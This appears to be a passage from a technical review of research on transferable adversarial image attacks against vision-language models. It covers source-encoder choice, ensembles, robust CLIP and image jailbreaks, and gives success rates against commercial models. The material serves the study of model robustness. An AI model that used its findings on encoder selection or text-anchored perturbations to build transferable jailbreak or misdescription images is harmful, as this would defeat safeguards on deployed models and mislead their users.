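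The choice of threshold can greatly change the measured success rate. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced the original M-Attack, reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o with the lenient threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) measured 22.4% for M-Attack on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.4.

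The loosest keyword measure, by contrast, overstates success. Zhao and colleagues retested AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that uses a single CLIP encoder. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 13% to 14% of images, but the judge counted no more than 2% as successes. Many of these matches were probably accidental.

### Shared weights, patch size and training data

Targets that share the source's encoder are the easiest to fool. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, so an attacker who downloads it has part of both targets. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that must respect price limits, reports success rates of 82% when the target encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT. EVA-CLIP and SigLIP are variants of CLIP with different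 training recipes, and InternViT belongs to the InternVL family. The paper calls these figures preliminary and rounds them. The EVA-CLIP and InternViT encoders it tested are far larger than ViT-L/14, so size may also contribute to the drop, along with the unshared weights.

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 images to measure how well attacks transfer between pairs of encoders. The table shows their scores for four CLIP encoders of the same basic size. A higher score means better transfer. Two of the encoders come from OpenAI, and the other two were trained on LAION, a public dataset of captioned images. The number after "B" in each name is the patch width in pixels.

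| Source | OpenAI B/16 | LAION B/16 | OpenAI B/32 | LAION B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16 | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – |

Matching the patch size mattered more than matching the training data when the target had 32-pixel patches. Against OpenAI's B/32, the LAION encoder with the same patch size scored 0.58, while OpenAI's B/16 scored 0.37. Against targets with 16-pixel patches, the source's patch size made little difference. An attacker who doesn't know the target's patch size would therefore do better with a 32-pixel source, at least among these four.

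A model can be a good source without being trained on captions. DINOv2 encoders learn from images alone, yet attacks made on them scored better against CLIP encoders than attacks made on CLIP encoders usually scored against DINOv2. Larger DINOv2 models were worse sources, with the small version averaging 0.36 over the same seven CLIP and BLIP-2 targets, the base version 0.35 and the large version 0.31. Three models from one family are too few to establish the effect of size, but *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) also found that base-sized CLIP transformers transferred relatively well. Convolutional CLIP encoders were poor sources for attacks on transformer targets, as convolutional classifiers were in earlier comparisons.

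Resolution matters partly because resizing or cropping moves an image relative to the encoder's grid of patches. After an 8-pixel shift, half the content of a 16-pixel patch comes from its neighbour. Zhao and colleagues compared a transformer's gradients for pairs of overlapping crops and found that their cosine similarity fell below 0.1 when the crops' shared area was less than 80% of their combined area. A ResNet-50's gradient pattern was much more stable. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten crops at each step to reduce this variation between crops. These results explain why resolution could affect transfer, but they don't come from comparisons of sources that differ only in resolution.

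### Commercial models respond to different sources

The pair of source encoders that works best against one commercial model can be nearly useless against another. Zhao and colleagues ran the same attack with four encoder pairs, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. The table gives targeted success rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Source pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
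| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Perturbations made for large patches may work better on Claude 3.7 because of how it processes images, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this. Zhao and colleagues responded by combining four CLIP encoders that covered three patch sizes. This set succeeded on 99% of images against GPT-4o, 67% against Claude 3.7 and 97% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mixing patch sizes thus protected the attacker from choosing a bad size, but it did not beat the best pair of encoders against Claude.

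They then tested three sets of source models on models released in 2026, changing nothing else about the attack. Two of the sets include InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model.

| Target | Four CLIP encoders | The same four, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 | Three of the four, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 73% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 75% | 62% |
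| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 99% | 100% |

Adding two sources from outside the CLIP family raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, but each rate comes from only 100 image pairs. Another table in the paper, for the four CLIP encoders and the same budget, gives 68% for GPT-6 Astra and 58% for GPT-6 Luna. These rates differ from those above by 8 and 18 points, as much as the gain from adding sources. On 1,000 pairs, the four-encoder attack succeeded 53% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6 Luna. A gain from adding sources is still plausible, since CLIP sources transferred poorly to DINOv2 and a commercial encoder might resemble either CLIP or DINOv2.

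The algorithm made a larger difference than the source set. MPCAttack, an older attack, succeeded on 48% of images against GPT-6 Astra with the sources in the last column, compared with 74% for M-Attack-V2. Comparisons between published attacks often change both the algorithm and the sources. In the test with the 0.8 threshold, for example, a newer attack raised success on GPT-5.4 from 2.1% to 17.7%, but it also added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to M-Attack's three CLIP encoders.

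Newer models aren't always harder to fool. With the four CLIP encoders, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on every image against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort but on only 60% against GPT-6 Astra. With the same encoders, its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judge also changed between these tests, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol.

Against the GPT-6 models, the attack also needs a fairly large budget. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 13% to 20% of images.

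### How transfer grows with the number of sources

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made targeted examples on 1 to 64 image classifiers at once and tested them on other classifiers. The success rate roughly followed

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C$$

where $T$ is the number of sources, and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target model and the chosen class. Each doubling of $T$ adds the same number of points. If one source gives 20% and each doubling adds 8 points, 64 sources give 68%, but the last 8 points take 32 extra models. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

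The clear logarithmic pattern appeared only with attacks that reduce conflict between the sources' gradients. When the attack only added momentum to the averaged gradient, the gradients cancelled each other out more as sources were added, and success improved less.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the average loss over a population of models approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/T$. The proof assumes that the source models are drawn independently at random from that population. Downloaded models share data and designs, so the theorem doesn't directly predict the measured curve, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

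They then used 12 CLIP encoders to attack commercial models. The next table gives success rates averaged over five goal classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). A GPT judge counted an attack as successful if the model's description mentioned the goal class.

| Target | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% |

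The goal class mattered as much as the target model. At 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the goal class in 99% of cases when it was a cat but in only 52% when it was a car. Under Liu and colleagues' stricter measure, an example also fails if the judge finds the image badly distorted. By that measure, the success rate at 8/255 was still above 30% for most goal classes.

Huang and colleagues studied a harder problem, which is to find one perturbation that works on every image. Their method, X-Transfer, draws on a pool of CLIP encoders and at each step selects a few that the current perturbation fools least. The attack was untargeted, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 12/255. They defined success as the relative fall in a task score:

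$$\frac{s_{\mathrm{clean}}-s_{\mathrm{adv}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The classification score is accuracy. The captioning score measures agreement with captions written by people, so a 30% fall could mean that some captions became completely wrong or that many became slightly worse. The caption results below use the MSCOCO dataset.

| Encoders in the pool | Classification, nine CLIP encoders | OpenFlamingo-3B captions | LLaVA-7B captions | BLIP-2 captions |
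|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 34.1% | 9.4% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 39.6% | 21.0% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 53.3% | 29.6% | 64.1% |

The pools did not contain the target encoders, so shared weights can't explain the gains. The classification results don't fit the logarithmic rule well, since doubling the pool from 16 to 32 added 4.4 points and doubling it again added only 2. The larger pools also used more encoders at each step, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pool size.

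Using more encoders helped more than choosing carefully among them. With 16 in the pool, random selection reached 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for X-Transfer's selection rule. The encoders the rule picked most often were mostly transformers, some very large, and were trained on several different datasets. The rule picked them because they were hard to fool, which does not necessarily make an encoder a good source on its own.

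Small ensembles can provide much of the benefit of larger ones. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports success rates on GPT-4o of 13% and 16% with two vision-language models used separately as sources, 41% with both together, and only 45% after adding two more (figures rounded).

Perturbations made with more source models look more like recognisable objects or scenes. Liu and colleagues saw the goal class emerge in theirs, and Huang and colleagues saw building-like shapes in untargeted ones. Combining many encoders may therefore act like using a robust source, leaving mainly the coarse patterns that different models share. With a large enough perturbation budget, the attack nearly draws the goal faintly over the original picture, so success is weaker evidence of hidden weaknesses in the target.

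### Robust versions of CLIP

Small adversarial perturbations made using adversarially trained CLIP encoders rarely transferred to the standard version. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* changed only the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5 and ran untargeted attacks at 4/255 on questions that every version had answered correctly. Direct attacks on the standard CLIP version succeeded 35.0% of the time, while attacks transferred from three robust versions succeeded only 0.8% to 2.4% of the time.

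Differences in adversarial training may explain why transfer rates varied among the robust versions. The two highest rates were between FARE and SimCLIP, which both fine-tune CLIP without labels. Attacks to or from TeCoA, which uses text during adversarial training, succeeded little more than half as often.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that slightly robust ResNet-50s fooled CLIP more often than a standard one did. Those attacks had four times the budget, and their source models had much milder adversarial training. A slightly robust CLIP encoder might be a better source than either a standard or a highly robust one, but testing this would require adversarially training several encoders with different budgets.

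### Images meant to elicit forbidden text

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it would normally refuse. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether image jailbreaks transfer. They optimised an image to make harmful answers more likely across many requests, then gave it to other models. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

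The study covered more than 40 open models. Every adversarial image succeeded against the model it was made for, but almost none succeeded against other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the original target. Optimising one image against eight models at once was about as easy as attacking one, but the resulting image still didn't transfer to models outside the group.

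Transfer appeared only between close relatives. The table shows approximate scores for variants of one model, all of which started from the same weights.

| Model tested | Score with the jailbreak image |
|---|---|
| The attacked model | 87.5% |
| Variants trained with additional datasets | 40–60%, up from 15% |
| The attacked model after two more passes through its data | 40%, up from 30% |
| A variant that trained its projector first | No transfer |

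An image made on eight closely related models worked almost as well on a ninth as a direct attack, except when the ninth was the variant whose projector was trained first. Closeness to the target therefore mattered more than the number of sources. In contrast, attacks meant to make a model misdescribe an image improved with varied encoders that had no special relation to the target.

### Why misdescription transfers better

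Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the failure to where the attack acts. They argue that changes to a model's input can transfer, while changes to its internal representation transfer only if the two models arrange their representations alike. Suppose one model computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input. A second model rotates the representation by a matrix $Q^{-1}$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

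$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w$$

The models give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects them equally. But adding $\delta$ to the representation shifts the first model's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If the rotation $Q$ is random and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first model, the second shift averages zero. With 4,096 dimensions, its size is typically about 1.6% of the first shift's.

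Their experiments fit this account. Perturbations added inside one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rarely worked inside another, even when optimised against several networks. In language models, optimised vectors placed before the prompt failed to transfer between independently developed models, but did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose representations had cosine similarities above 0.9. Text jailbreaks made on two vision-language models had success rates of up to 100% on some of the 14 others.

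Gupta and colleagues treat an image as a change to the language model's internal state, because the image reaches the language model only through the encoder and projector. The projected image representations were dissimilar across models. When the researchers directly optimised the projector's output vectors, the jailbreaks transferred, which suggests that the projector was the obstacle to transfer. An ordinary user can't do this, since a deployed model accepts only the image.

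Misdescription attacks transfer well even though they also pass through the projector, probably because of how the projector is trained. A developer trains it so that the encoder's output for a cat leads that particular language model to talk about a cat. An altered image that the encoder represents as a cat can use this learned connection in every model, even if the projectors work differently. A jailbreak image instead relies on an unusual response from one projector and language model, which the developers of other models had no reason to reproduce. This would also explain why sharing an encoder wasn't enough for jailbreak images to transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

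If so, an image jailbreak should transfer better when it works through what the encoder recognises. *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with an attack on the encoder's representation that did transfer. Its success rate was 60% with CLIP as the source, 55% with BLIP and 50% with SigLIP, so the choice among these encoders mattered only moderately. On MiniGPT-4, matching a goal in CLIP's representation succeeded 18.2% of the time, and adding a push away from the image's original meaning raised this to 55.6%. A GPT model judged these answers, while Schaeffer and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and a different scale, so how much the attack improved on theirs is unknown.
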